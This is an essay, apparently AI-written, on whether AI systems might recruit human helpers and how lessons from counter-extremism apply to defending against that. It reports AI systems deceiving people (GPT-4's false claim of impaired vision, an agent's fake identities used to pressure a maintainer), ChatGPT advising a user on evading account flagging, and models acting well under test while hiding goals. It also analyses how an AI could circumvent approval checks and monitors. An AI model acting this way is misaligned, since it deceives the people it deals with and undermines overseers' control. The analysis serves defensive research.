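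Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. In its latest known filing, reported on 16 July in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argues that words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model cannot be a "hazard" that supports a claim for damages. It also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the use of tools like Gemini. These arguments could succeed even if every message in the complaint is genuine, so a dismissal would not show that the father's account is false, nor would letting the case continue confirm it.

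If the account is accurate, Gemini's messages closely resemble recruitment, offering the user a cause, a relationship, an enemy and a task. But a model that continues whatever story its user has begun could write such messages without having a goal of escaping. Comparing many users could help distinguish the two. If the same model led people with unrelated fantasies towards the same practical step, such as copying it to another computer, that would suggest a goal of its own. If each user's mission came from that user's own fears and interests, the model was more likely just continuing the story.

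Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes the Gavalas case as part of a wave of lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly inspired violence. The 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raised similar questions because the attacker had used ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so some future attackers will be among them by chance. The cases make it plausible that chatbots can push a vulnerable person further towards violence, but they cannot show how often this happens, or how often a chatbot talks someone out of it.

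### Fake identities and a software maintainer

Most evidence about AI systems that seek helpers on their own initiative comes from tests. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, an agent (an AI system that can take actions on a computer) used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code.

Human attackers have already succeeded with this method. XZ Utils is a compression tool that many Linux systems use. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share the work. The maintainer gave access to a helpful contributor called Jia Tan, who later added a back door. An engineer found it in March 2024, shortly before it would have spread widely, after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

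In both cases, the target would have been a deceived helper. The agent used fake identities to try to make one request look like the opinion of several people, so that the maintainer would accept the code. The July runs show that an agent can try this kind of social pressure. However, an agent that invents identities to complete an assigned task is still working for whoever assigned it. The attempt would be AI recruitment only if the agent had its own reason for wanting the code accepted.

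### Paid helpers

The best-known case of an AI system using a paid worker also comes from a test. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 falsely replied that it was a person with impaired vision, and he solved the puzzle, so he was deceived as well as paid. A researcher operated the web browser for the model, so it did not arrange the job alone, but it made up the excuse itself.

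AI agents can now look for workers more directly through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 that lets them book people for physical tasks such as collecting packages or attending meetings. In its early weeks, far more people offered to work than agents offered jobs, and some of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. A person or company has usually set the agent's goal and supplied the money, but the worker might have no way of knowing if nobody had.

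Paying people avoids most of the uncertainty in the persuasion experiments, because it doesn't require changing a worker's opinions or keeping him loyal for months. A worker who collects a parcel also takes little risk, as far as he knows. A misaligned system would still need money and an account, and unusual jobs might make people suspicious. None of the known cases shows a system paying people for a goal of its own.

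### Users who take a model's side

Some people have supported an AI system without pay or any obvious trick. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine was testing the chatbot LaMDA when he became convinced that it was a person with rights. He said publicly that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. Google rejected his claims and dismissed him. He is the nearest known example of a convinced supporter, although nothing suggests that LaMDA had a plan to recruit him.

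Attachment can also spread among ordinary users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users demanded the older model back, and some described losing a friend or partner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Users campaigned again before the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Their protests helped keep the model available for about six months after OpenAI had meant to retire it.

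The users who campaigned for GPT-4o had their own reasons to want it, including its usefulness and warm style, and there is no good evidence that the model organised them. An AI may gain political cover without planning to, since people will defend a product they love. But the campaign had limited power. OpenAI could restore the model at little risk, and still withdrew it once few customers were using it.

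*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* further claims that some people with "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that develop during heavy chatbot use, already act in the interests of AI personas. It gives no count of these people and no comparison with their earlier behaviour. A commenter on the essay imagined a likeable AI that attracts talented people and helps them work together on its behalf. The commenter had also noticed that the people who seem most attached to chatbots are rarely the young engineers and security specialists whose skills would be most useful. This is one person's impression of online posts, and an AI system with a different style might appeal to a different group.

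## How far does AI recruitment resemble extremist recruitment?

No case of AI recruitment has been confirmed outside tests, so any lesson from counter-extremism depends on an analogy between a well-documented activity and one that is still mostly hypothetical. Extremist and AI recruiters can both use belief, affection, deception or money, and both want people who can do what the recruiter cannot. The table lists the main differences between them. Its last column is inference, not a research finding.

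| Feature | Extremist recruitment | AI recruitment | Defence the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Many scattered people | A few models run by known companies, plus open-weight copies | Recruiter-side measures, except against the copies |
| Visibility | Friends and relatives often notice | Only the provider can see the conversation | Recruiter-side measures, with point defence as a backstop |
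| Recruit's task | Violence | Often an ordinary, lawful act | Point defence, except in politics |
| Numbers needed | Many people for a lasting campaign | Sometimes one well-placed person | Point defence |
| Coordination | Loose | One system could direct every recruit | Recruiter-side measures |
| Speed | Months or years | Possibly hours | Recruiter-side measures |
| Worst outcome | Mass murder | Possibly a permanent loss of control | Whatever defenders can test in advance |

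### Recruiters with a known address

After Telegram's 2019 purge, Islamic State supporters opened 105 new channels, since almost any of them could replace a colleague who had lost his account. By contrast, few organisations can build a leading AI model, and most people reach one through the company that runs it, so when that company changes the model, the change affects every user's conversations.

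The risk also depends heavily on the model. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. They gave each chatbot scripted prompts about Jews, women and migrants in ten-turn conversations, and rated about 1,800 responses for risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 216 high-risk responses, 162 came from a single fringe chatbot, Gab.ai's Arya, and roughly two-thirds of the rest came from two mainstream models, Nomi and Gemini. Three companies could therefore have prevented about nine in ten of the high-risk responses by changing their products, whereas police have never been able to stop a similar share of extremist recruiters by acting against so few targets.

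Researchers wrote the prompts, so the study cannot show how the responses would have affected real users. When chatbots did encourage recruitment, they directed users to human movements or suggested founding one, rather than recruiting for their own ends.

Arya also shows that knowing which company runs a chatbot is not enough. Dukić and colleagues trace Arya's answers to how its developers set it up, and a company that wants its chatbot to behave like this will change it only if the law requires it to. Canada may soon have such a law. Bill C-34 would oblige chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026) reported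 that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November.

Open-weight models are the main exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Open weights are not dangerous in themselves, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 was among the least harmful in the study. But someone who wanted a recruiter could remove its safeguards. Defenders would then have to chase many scattered recruiters that are easy to replace, as the police do.

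### Varga's argument: an environment with no recruiter

Even when the company is known, there may be no recruiter to discredit. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) argues that counter-terrorism officials treat AI as a tool that extremists misuse. He thinks it can also be an environment in which a person's grievances harden without the user or the developer intending it. He does not claim that the chatbot has a goal, so his argument concerns cases like Chail's more than AI recruitment in the strict sense.

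He proposes five mechanisms. Training rewards a chatbot for agreeing, so it endorses the user's grievances. The user becomes attached to it. Each session begins where the last one ended, so extreme statements gradually come to seem normal. Nobody else sees the conversation. Finally, the chatbot repeats the user's own words and reasoning, so the user believes he reached his conclusions alone.

This last mechanism is the most serious problem for diffuse defence. According to Varga, counter-narratives and deradicalisation programmes work by getting a person to identify and reject an outside influence, such as a preacher or an online group, but someone who thinks he worked everything out for himself sees no such influence to reject.

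Varga says that the framework is his own and that parts of it extend older ideas to a new setting. He recommends that platforms monitor conversations for signs of escalation, and he founded Risk Analytics International, a firm that has developed a system for monitoring people's conversations with AI. This commercial interest does not make him wrong, but his case needs support from people who don't have one.

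Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation had warned about chatbots built to radicalise people. In *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Allen (2025) considers ordinary chatbots that mirror a user's delusions a more likely problem in the near term. But he calls radicalisation by chatbot "exceedingly rare" and, writing before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, found only two possible cases with a political element. These were Chail and a 17-year-old in France, accused of planning a jihadist attack, who claimed that ChatGPT had partly radicalised him. Allen compares such people to John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*. Many others watched the film without shooting anyone. Allen thinks a chatbot is more likely than a film to have this effect because it responds to the user.

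*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* also cites Conway's argument that people could radicalise online without direct contact with a recruiter even before chatbots. If counter-narratives need a recruiter to discredit, they already had this limitation before ChatGPT.

Counter-narratives probably don't depend on who made the claim they challenge. Those that reduced risk factors in the review by Carthy and colleagues included examples that contradicted a stereotype and alternative accounts of events, both of which challenge the claim itself. In the tests by Dukić and colleagues, 56 per cent of the high-risk responses introduced or endorsed a conspiracy theory, often a familiar one such as the "Great Replacement". A counter-narrative can answer such a theory even if the believer first heard it from a chatbot. Varga's objection is much stronger when the fantasy belongs to one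 person. No public campaign could have prepared an answer to the mission that Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas.

There is little evidence that people hold on more firmly to opinions that a chatbot helped them form. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the AI's effect had faded by the time the researchers asked participants again. Those experiments used single conversations about public policy, though, and months with a companion chatbot might have a more lasting effect.

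A chatbot does not have to agree with its user. In tests by Dukić and colleagues, general-purpose chatbots actively challenged or redirected the user in about 43 per cent of responses, and companion chatbots did so in about 32 per cent. Claude was the only one that consistently calmed conversations down. But the mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 over ten turns, which gives some support to Varga's idea of gradual normalisation. If the environment is the problem, the companies that design it can change it. His argument therefore weakens the case for counter-narratives but strengthens the case for measures aimed at the recruiter.

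### What outsiders miss and the provider can see

Varga discusses five recent cases, including the Cybertruck explosion, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. In nearly all of them, the AI's involvement was invisible to counter-terrorism monitoring. But all five ended in an attack or an attempt, so they are cases in which monitoring had failed, for whatever reason. The authorities did foil the French plot, even though the suspect allegedly used ChatGPT.

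Human attackers often reveal their beliefs or intentions to other people, which researchers call leakage. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) cites a study by Gill and colleagues of 119 people who carried out or planned attacks alone. In 79 per cent of cases other people knew of the person's extremist ideology, and in 64 per cent family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, puts leakage of any kind lower, at 46 per cent. These figures cover only known offenders, and planners who talk are more likely to become known.

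An extremist opinion is a poor warning sign by itself. In *The Base Rate Study*, 22.6 per cent of 2,108 ordinary people said they were aware of someone else's extremist ideology. A stated plan is far more useful, but attackers choose carefully whom they tell. Rose and Morrison examined the court records of 31 Americans inspired by Islamic State and found that they tended to express general support publicly online, but to discuss their intentions and plans aloud with people they took for sympathisers. If a chatbot takes the sympathiser's place, nobody who might call the police will hear the plan, but a record of it will exist on a company's servers.

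Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026, OpenAI and the police each knew only some of the warning signs. OpenAI's abuse detection had found the shooter's account, and the company banned it eight months before the attack without telling the police, according to DW. She then opened a second account. The reporters Cheng and Jones write that police had once removed guns from her home, which were later returned, and knew about her mental health problems. OpenAI is now in direct contact with the federal police's cybercrime centre, the office of Canada's AI minister says in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*.

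If a provider read the private conversations of 500 million users and wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 (both figures invented), it would have 50,000 innocent people to investigate. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist inventing a murder from someone planning one. He thinks a credible threat can be seen only in patterns across several sessions, which supports Varga's recommendation. Critics quoted in the same article fear that monitoring would flag minorities unfairly and deter people from using chatbots for mental health support.

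These objections are weaker when the AI system is the suspect. A provider that finds its model urging users to copy it to another computer can correct the model without reporting any customer to the police. The provider may also be the only one able to notice. A clerk who believes that his manager sent the instruction has no secret for relatives to learn, as they did in 64 per cent of Gill's cases. If the provider misses the conversation, or there is no provider because the model is an open-weight copy, the next chance to stop the clerk is a check on his actions.

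### Approving, voting and passing on a file

Most people with violent opinions never act on them, partly because killing is difficult, dangerous and, to nearly everyone, wrong. An AI system might need only an ordinary favour, such as an engineer approving a software change, a manager hiring a particular contractor, or an assistant passing on a file. These tasks carry little risk and go against nobody's conscience, so the gap between agreeing and acting is probably much narrower than in terrorism. The donations Claude obtained for Save the Children are consistent with this, although they are evidence about only one easy and generous act.

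If an AI recruits people to do ordinary things, such as approving a request or hiring a contractor, a diffuse defence will be harder to make work. Campaigns against terrorism can draw on moral revulsion, but staff cannot learn to feel that about routine approvals. Bystanders will see nothing suspicious to report, and police cannot arrest someone for hiring a contractor. A point defence could still work because it examines the act, whatever the motive.

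A check on approvals would be harder to design than a metal detector. An airport can ban guns outright because hardly any passenger needs to carry one onto a plane, but a company cannot ban approvals. The check has to separate the few harmful approvals from thousands of legitimate ones that look the same. If it delays every approval, staff will be tempted to go round it.

Point defence can do almost nothing against political persuasion. A democracy can check who is entitled to vote, but it must not reject votes because of who persuaded the voter. The remaining defences are to restrict what the AI may do and to help people judge its claims for themselves, so the weak record of diffuse defence is not a reason to abandon it in politics.

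### One insider, or many under one direction

A campaign to change a government's policy usually needs a steady supply of people, although a lone attacker needs no movement. An AI system trying to obtain a copy of its own software might need only one employee with the right access. In an invented example, if 200 employees have that access and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing, approaching them all would produce four recruits on average.

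| Situation | Chance that the system gets what it wants |
|---|---|
| Any one of 200 employees can do it | 98% |
| The same, after training that halves each employee's chance of agreeing | 87% |
| Employees work in 100 fixed pairs, and both members must agree | 4% |
| The same pairs, but the second member agrees in half the cases where the first does | 63% |

Training that halves recruitment would be a great success in counter-extremism, but it barely helps against recruitment by AI. Requiring two people to agree works far better. Training is easier to target than in counter-extremism, because the employer knows which 200 people matter and does not have to train a million to reach them. The AI system also risks being reported when it approaches so many people. If each of the 200 had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent.

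In the last row, the two decisions are not independent, because a system that talks to both members of a pair can tell each that the other has already checked the request. Training then becomes more valuable again, since halving each person's chance of agreeing would reduce the 63 per cent to 39.

Even human attackers who act alone are not fully independent. In *Scattered Attacks*, Malthaner, O'Connor and Lindekilde point out that most lone attackers have ties to radical circles and that their attacks cluster in time and place. They suggest this happens because different people react to the same event, methods spread from one attacker to the next, and some attackers deliberately present their violence as part of a campaign. This coordination is loose, whereas a single AI system could give each recruit one harmless-looking piece of a job without revealing the whole plan.

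Central direction also has a weakness, because all the instructions would pass through one system, and its provider might discover the whole operation by comparing conversations. By contrast, investigators who arrest a lone extremist rarely learn who the next one will be.

### Speed, and failures that teach nothing

Extremist movements adapt slowly. Malthaner and colleagues suggest that successful policing led some movements to give up central command and leave individuals to act on their own. An AI recruiter could try new approaches much faster. According to *They're Recruiting Our Children*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a human recruiter might manage five to ten conversations at once and an AI thousands. The exact numbers are guesswork, but the difference in scale is real, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots.

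Chatbots can also help people evade safeguards. ChatGPT reportedly told the Tumbler Ridge attacker how to avoid having her account flagged again. This suggests that a fixed filter would not last long against an AI system protecting a plan of its own, although ChatGPT was not doing that here, since the attacker was looking for the advice.

A deployed model that talks to many users does not normally carry lessons from one to the next unless its developer retrains it or gives it a shared memory. Defenders can also move quickly. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after concerns that it was so agreeable that it reinforced harmful beliefs, whereas American airports took years to adopt universal screening. Speed therefore favours whoever controls the model and disadvantages any defence that requires retraining many people each time the recruitment approach changes.

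Governments have mostly learned to stop terrorists from attacks they failed to prevent. More than a hundred American hijackings took place before screening became universal, and airlines reinforced cockpit doors only after September 2001. An interrupted time series, which compares outcomes before and after a change, needs such a history. If an AI system used human allies to gain control that people could not take back, there would be no later period to study. People disagree about how likely that is. Smaller failures may well come first and give warning, but a system capable of planning would have a reason to wait until it could succeed.

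### Testing resistance before it matters

Defenders against AI recruitment have a large advantage over CVE because they can experiment with the recruiter. Researchers can let a chatbot argue with thousands of people about public policy, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, and could give a random half of them some protection first. No university would allow a similar experiment with a jihadist recruiter. Researchers can also use the same model with every participant and repeat the test when a new model appears. Such experiments can rule out weak defences cheaply, as one did with labels on AI-generated messages.

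A trial of training can measure what people do instead of what they think. An employer could have a chatbot ask staff to approve a dummy invoice, much as many companies already send fake phishing emails. If 20 per cent of untrained staff approved it, the trial would need about 900 people in each group to detect a fall to 15 per cent among trained staff. A trial of a programme that halves a 1-in-10,000 risk of violence would need 470,000 in each group.

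Experiments still rely on proxy outcomes, measuring whether volunteers approve a dummy invoice rather than whether they would help an AI system escape. The volunteers have little to lose, and the chatbot argues for whatever the researchers choose, in a conversation that usually ends within an hour. An AI system with its own goal could choose whom to approach and when, and might spend a year earning that person's trust.

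Tests are also weak evidence about rare failures. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could still be about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of approach the testers had thought of.

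### Which lessons survive

Two lessons from counter-extremism apply almost unchanged to AI recruitment. A programme should not be judged by whether it changes opinions, although this warning matters less when the act is easy, and a defence should be placed where the attacker cannot avoid it. Displacement, in which a blocked attacker switches to another target or method, could be worse than in terrorism. Hijackers who met a metal detector often lacked the skill to do anything else, but an AI system that can talk to anybody could give up on an engineer and try his manager, a supplier or a stranger it can pay. A check on one company's approvals would then mainly protect that company.

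CVE programmes that singled out Muslims sometimes damaged the trust that the authorities needed. An employer or government that treated everyone fond of a chatbot as a security risk could make the same mistake, and would give those people a reason to hide the chatbot's requests.

The lesson about removing recruiters changes most when the recruiter is an AI. Removing extremist recruiters usually brought a partial and often temporary gain. Removal could work completely against a model that only one company runs, but it might hardly work at all once copies of the model have been published. How much of the counter-extremism record applies may therefore depend more on whether the most persuasive models stay on their developers' computers than on human psychology.

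Extremism may be the wrong comparison for deceived and paid helpers. A clerk who obeys a forged instruction resembles a fraud victim, and a stranger paid to collect a parcel resembles an unwitting courier for smugglers. Fraud and smuggling happen every day, so banks and customs services have far more cases to learn from than counter-terrorism does. The history of extremism is most useful for understanding convinced supporters, but so far there is less evidence of them than of the other kinds of human ally.

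## What does this history suggest for defences against AI recruitment?

Nobody has tested a defence against an AI system that was recruiting for its own ends, so planners must rely on evidence from counter-terrorism, chatbot experiments and fraud. That evidence can support putting most of the effort into any one of three defences: checks on the acts a recruit would have to carry out, measures that make people harder to win over, or changes to the AI and restrictions on it.

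### Guarding the acts that matter

One argument for point defence is that it doesn't require defenders to know much about the recruiter. An AI system could try thousands of arguments on thousands of people, and no employer can prepare staff for all of them. But whether the system has convinced, deceived or paid a helper, the helper still has to do something, such as order a chemical, release a payment or approve a software change, and a check at that point can stop him. The collapse in American hijackings suggests that such checks can work.

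Some of the best evidence that point defence works against deception comes from office computer security. In early 2017 Google began requiring its staff to log in with a security key, a small device that proves the user's identity only to the genuine website. The key does not work on even a perfect copy of the login page, so an employee fooled by one gives the thief nothing useful. In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing (being tricked into giving away a password). Google was reporting on itself and had no comparison group, but the result is consistent with the key's design. The key protects only the login, so a deceived employee could still email a file to the wrong person.

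Screening of dangerous purchases works on the same principle. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens, and check who the customer is. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins. Screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of those the researchers predicted were most likely to still work, though they made none of the proteins to test this. Point defences need updates like this, as metal detectors did once hijackers turned to plastic guns. They also need to cover every supplier. In 2025 most countries did not require DNA companies to screen orders, so a customer refused by one company could try another.

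Many employers already require two people to approve a large payment or a change to important software, but this helps only if the second person has independent information. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate his finance chief and other colleagues. He had doubted the fraudsters' first email, but the familiar faces reassured him. The call would probably also have fooled a second approver who joined it, but phoning the finance chief on a number from the staff directory would have exposed the fraud. Criminals directed the AI, so this was not AI recruitment, but an AI system with its own goal could use the same trick.

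The strongest objection to this approach is that a recruiter can also win over the people who run the guarded points. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The workers used stolen identities, and Chapman kept their company laptops running in her Arizona home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. An AI system could get through an identity check in a similar way, by paying a real person to take it.

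Displacement is also a problem, so defenders have to guard every act that would be enough on its own to achieve an AI system's goal. If either a payment or a software change would achieve it, a strict check on payments alone would only shift the system's efforts to the software.

These objections apply mainly to checks that one person can waive. A Google employee who has been persuaded to trust a fake website still cannot make the security key work there. Defenders should therefore prefer checks that nobody can override alone. Some people, such as the administrators who issue replacement keys, will always be able to override them, and a point defence depends on those people being hard to recruit.

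### Strengthening people

Supporters of diffuse defence can begin their case with those administrators. A company cannot put a second guard behind every guard, so it eventually has to rely on someone's judgement. Training also stays with people wherever they work, so an engineer who has learned to check surprising claims may resist a request that nobody thought to guard against. Training helps in politics too, where point defence has no legitimate role.

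Few evaluations of counter-extremism programmes could have detected success, so the programmes' weak record does not refute this argument. Experiments with persuasive AI can detect success, and some of the results are encouraging.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not risen again two months later. About a quarter of participants ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, meaning they no longer believed the theory. The effect was much more lasting than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversations about public policy. This may be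 because the chatbot gave people specific facts about a question they already cared about, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were undecided about. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the ordinary version was nearly as effective. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, reversed the new beliefs. So people can recover from a misleading AI if they talk to an honest one, but someone who trusts the first chatbot may see no reason to consult another.

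ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from a counter-terrorism think tank in The Hague, proposes using AI to write counter-messages in the style and slang of people at risk. Practitioners would first test the messages on chatbots trained to imitate extremists, and keep those that changed the chatbots' answers. ICCT calls this testing risk-free, since no real person sees a message that might backfire. This could be an easy way to discard bad drafts. But a chatbot that imitates an extremist's writing may change its answers for different reasons than a real extremist would change their mind, so the messages that pass would still need a trial with people, and the analysis doesn't report one.

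Warnings have been less effective than conversations. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written policy arguments to about 1,600 Americans. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 points on average. Most people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far they were persuaded. This is not necessarily a failure of reasoning, since an argument written by an AI can still be right.

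Inoculation teaches people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) tested short videos teaching this, shown as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers who answered a question within a day were about 5 per cent better at recognising a technique. This gain is small but could be worthwhile across millions of viewers. However, recognising a technique in a quiz is only a proxy for resisting manipulation, and the experiment did not include a live AI persuader that could change its approach when the first one failed.

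The best evidence against this approach comes from a trial of phishing training, because it measured what people did. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health to several kinds of training or to none. Over eight months, everyone received ten kinds of fake phishing email. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half the employees had clicked at least once.

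An AI recruiter that kept trying and wrote each person a different message would have the same advantages. Supporters of training can point out that the trial mostly tested training that people ignored, since most employees spent a minute or less on it. Those who completed an interactive version did better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Training might achieve more if it focused on reporting recruitment attempts rather than resisting them. If 100 employees receive a suspicious request and one of them reports it, the security team can warn the other 99. Tips also expose many terrorist plots, but we don't know whether people would report a chatbot they like or rely on.

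### Acting on the recruiter

The main argument for recruiter-side measures is scale. A company that runs a model can change the model's behaviour in every conversation at once, before anyone has to resist recruitment or any guarded target comes under pressure. An employer, by contrast, has to train each new employee and install checks at each new target.

There is direct evidence that developers can change how models persuade. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to argue for clearly harmful causes, which earlier models had often done. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to spread false theories. Companies have also tried to make their models less inclined to flatter users. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable GPT-4o, and The New Republic reports that Anthropic announced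 large reductions in the same tendency in Claude in December 2025. The claim about Claude is Anthropic's own, and neither change is evidence that fewer users went on to do something harmful.

Official rules now treat manipulation as a serious risk, although not consistently. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to assess four risks in their most capable models: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It describes manipulation as aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. An engineer with the right password may not fit either description, though a company could deal with an attempt to recruit him under loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

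Developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion differently. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. A company can reasonably reserve its strictest procedures for weapons and cyberattacks, which are easier to define, but it then has no fixed level of persuasive ability at which it must add safeguards or delay a release.

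An article in The New Republic argues that public frameworks focus on catastrophes and are vague about lone users whom a chatbot draws towards violence. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should not encourage delusions, but OpenAI acknowledges in it that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The article recommends that law enforcement and civil society groups audit the frameworks. An audit would be most useful if it also covered the models' actual conversations, because models do not always follow the rules set for them.

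The strongest objection to relying on defences that act on the recruiter, here the AI model, is that they assume the developer controls it. If training has given the model a goal of its own, more training by the same company might not reveal or remove it, and a capable model could behave well whenever a test seemed likely. The company has no control over open-weight copies.

Companies can partly answer this objection by having a separate system monitor conversations for requests that serve the model more than the user, instead of relying on the model's own good behaviour. If engineers find a pattern of such requests, they can withdraw the model. This still requires the company to act on what it finds, even against its commercial interest. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best-known case in which a company found a warning and did too little about it.

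### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the secondary school (CP24, 2026). Reported death tolls differ mainly because some include her. The Canadian federal police's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (RCMP, 2026) refers to "eight victims and the suspect", and The New Republic's total of nine includes her. An early total of ten, which also included her, was a mistake, according to Global News (2026).

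Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed it, and the company closed it in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not told the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company also gave general reasons for a high threshold in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), arguing that a surprise police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. These are fair reasons not to report every violent conversation. But by closing the account without telling anyone, OpenAI lost sight of her on that account, and nobody who might have intervened learned what its staff had seen.

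The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Varga writes that she created it after the ban, but O'Leary gives no date. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI told a court that "the account" averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. OpenAI closed the first account in June, so these figures probably describe the second. If they do, she already had the second account by then, and OpenAI's mistake was failing to check whether a person it had just banned for violent content had another account open.

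Families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some of the suits claim the company's global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled such recommendations. OpenAI denies this.

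In November 2026 OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the cases. They argue that free-speech law protects conversations with a chatbot and that they had no duty to alert the police. Californian law can require psychotherapists to act when a patient makes a credible threat, but *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects that standard for itself. The company also says that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Outsiders cannot check this while the full record is sealed. Infobae reports that the province and the school district want the court to release the record with only the sensitive parts removed, while OpenAI says disclosure could harm the police investigation. On 17 December the judge is due to hear a request from Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street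 Journal*, to open the records.

The model's safeguards may also have failed. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later advised her on improving it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). If so, stricter account checks would have dealt with only part of the problem.

It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. About a month before the shooting, the police had reportedly returned the guns they took from her home. A warning from OpenAI might have changed that decision. But three days after the attack the police did not know where the main weapon used at the school had come from, so keeping the other guns might not have been enough. Security at the school also failed. According to an American criminal complaint against a man accused of conspiring with her, she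 first tried a locked door and then went in through an unlocked one.

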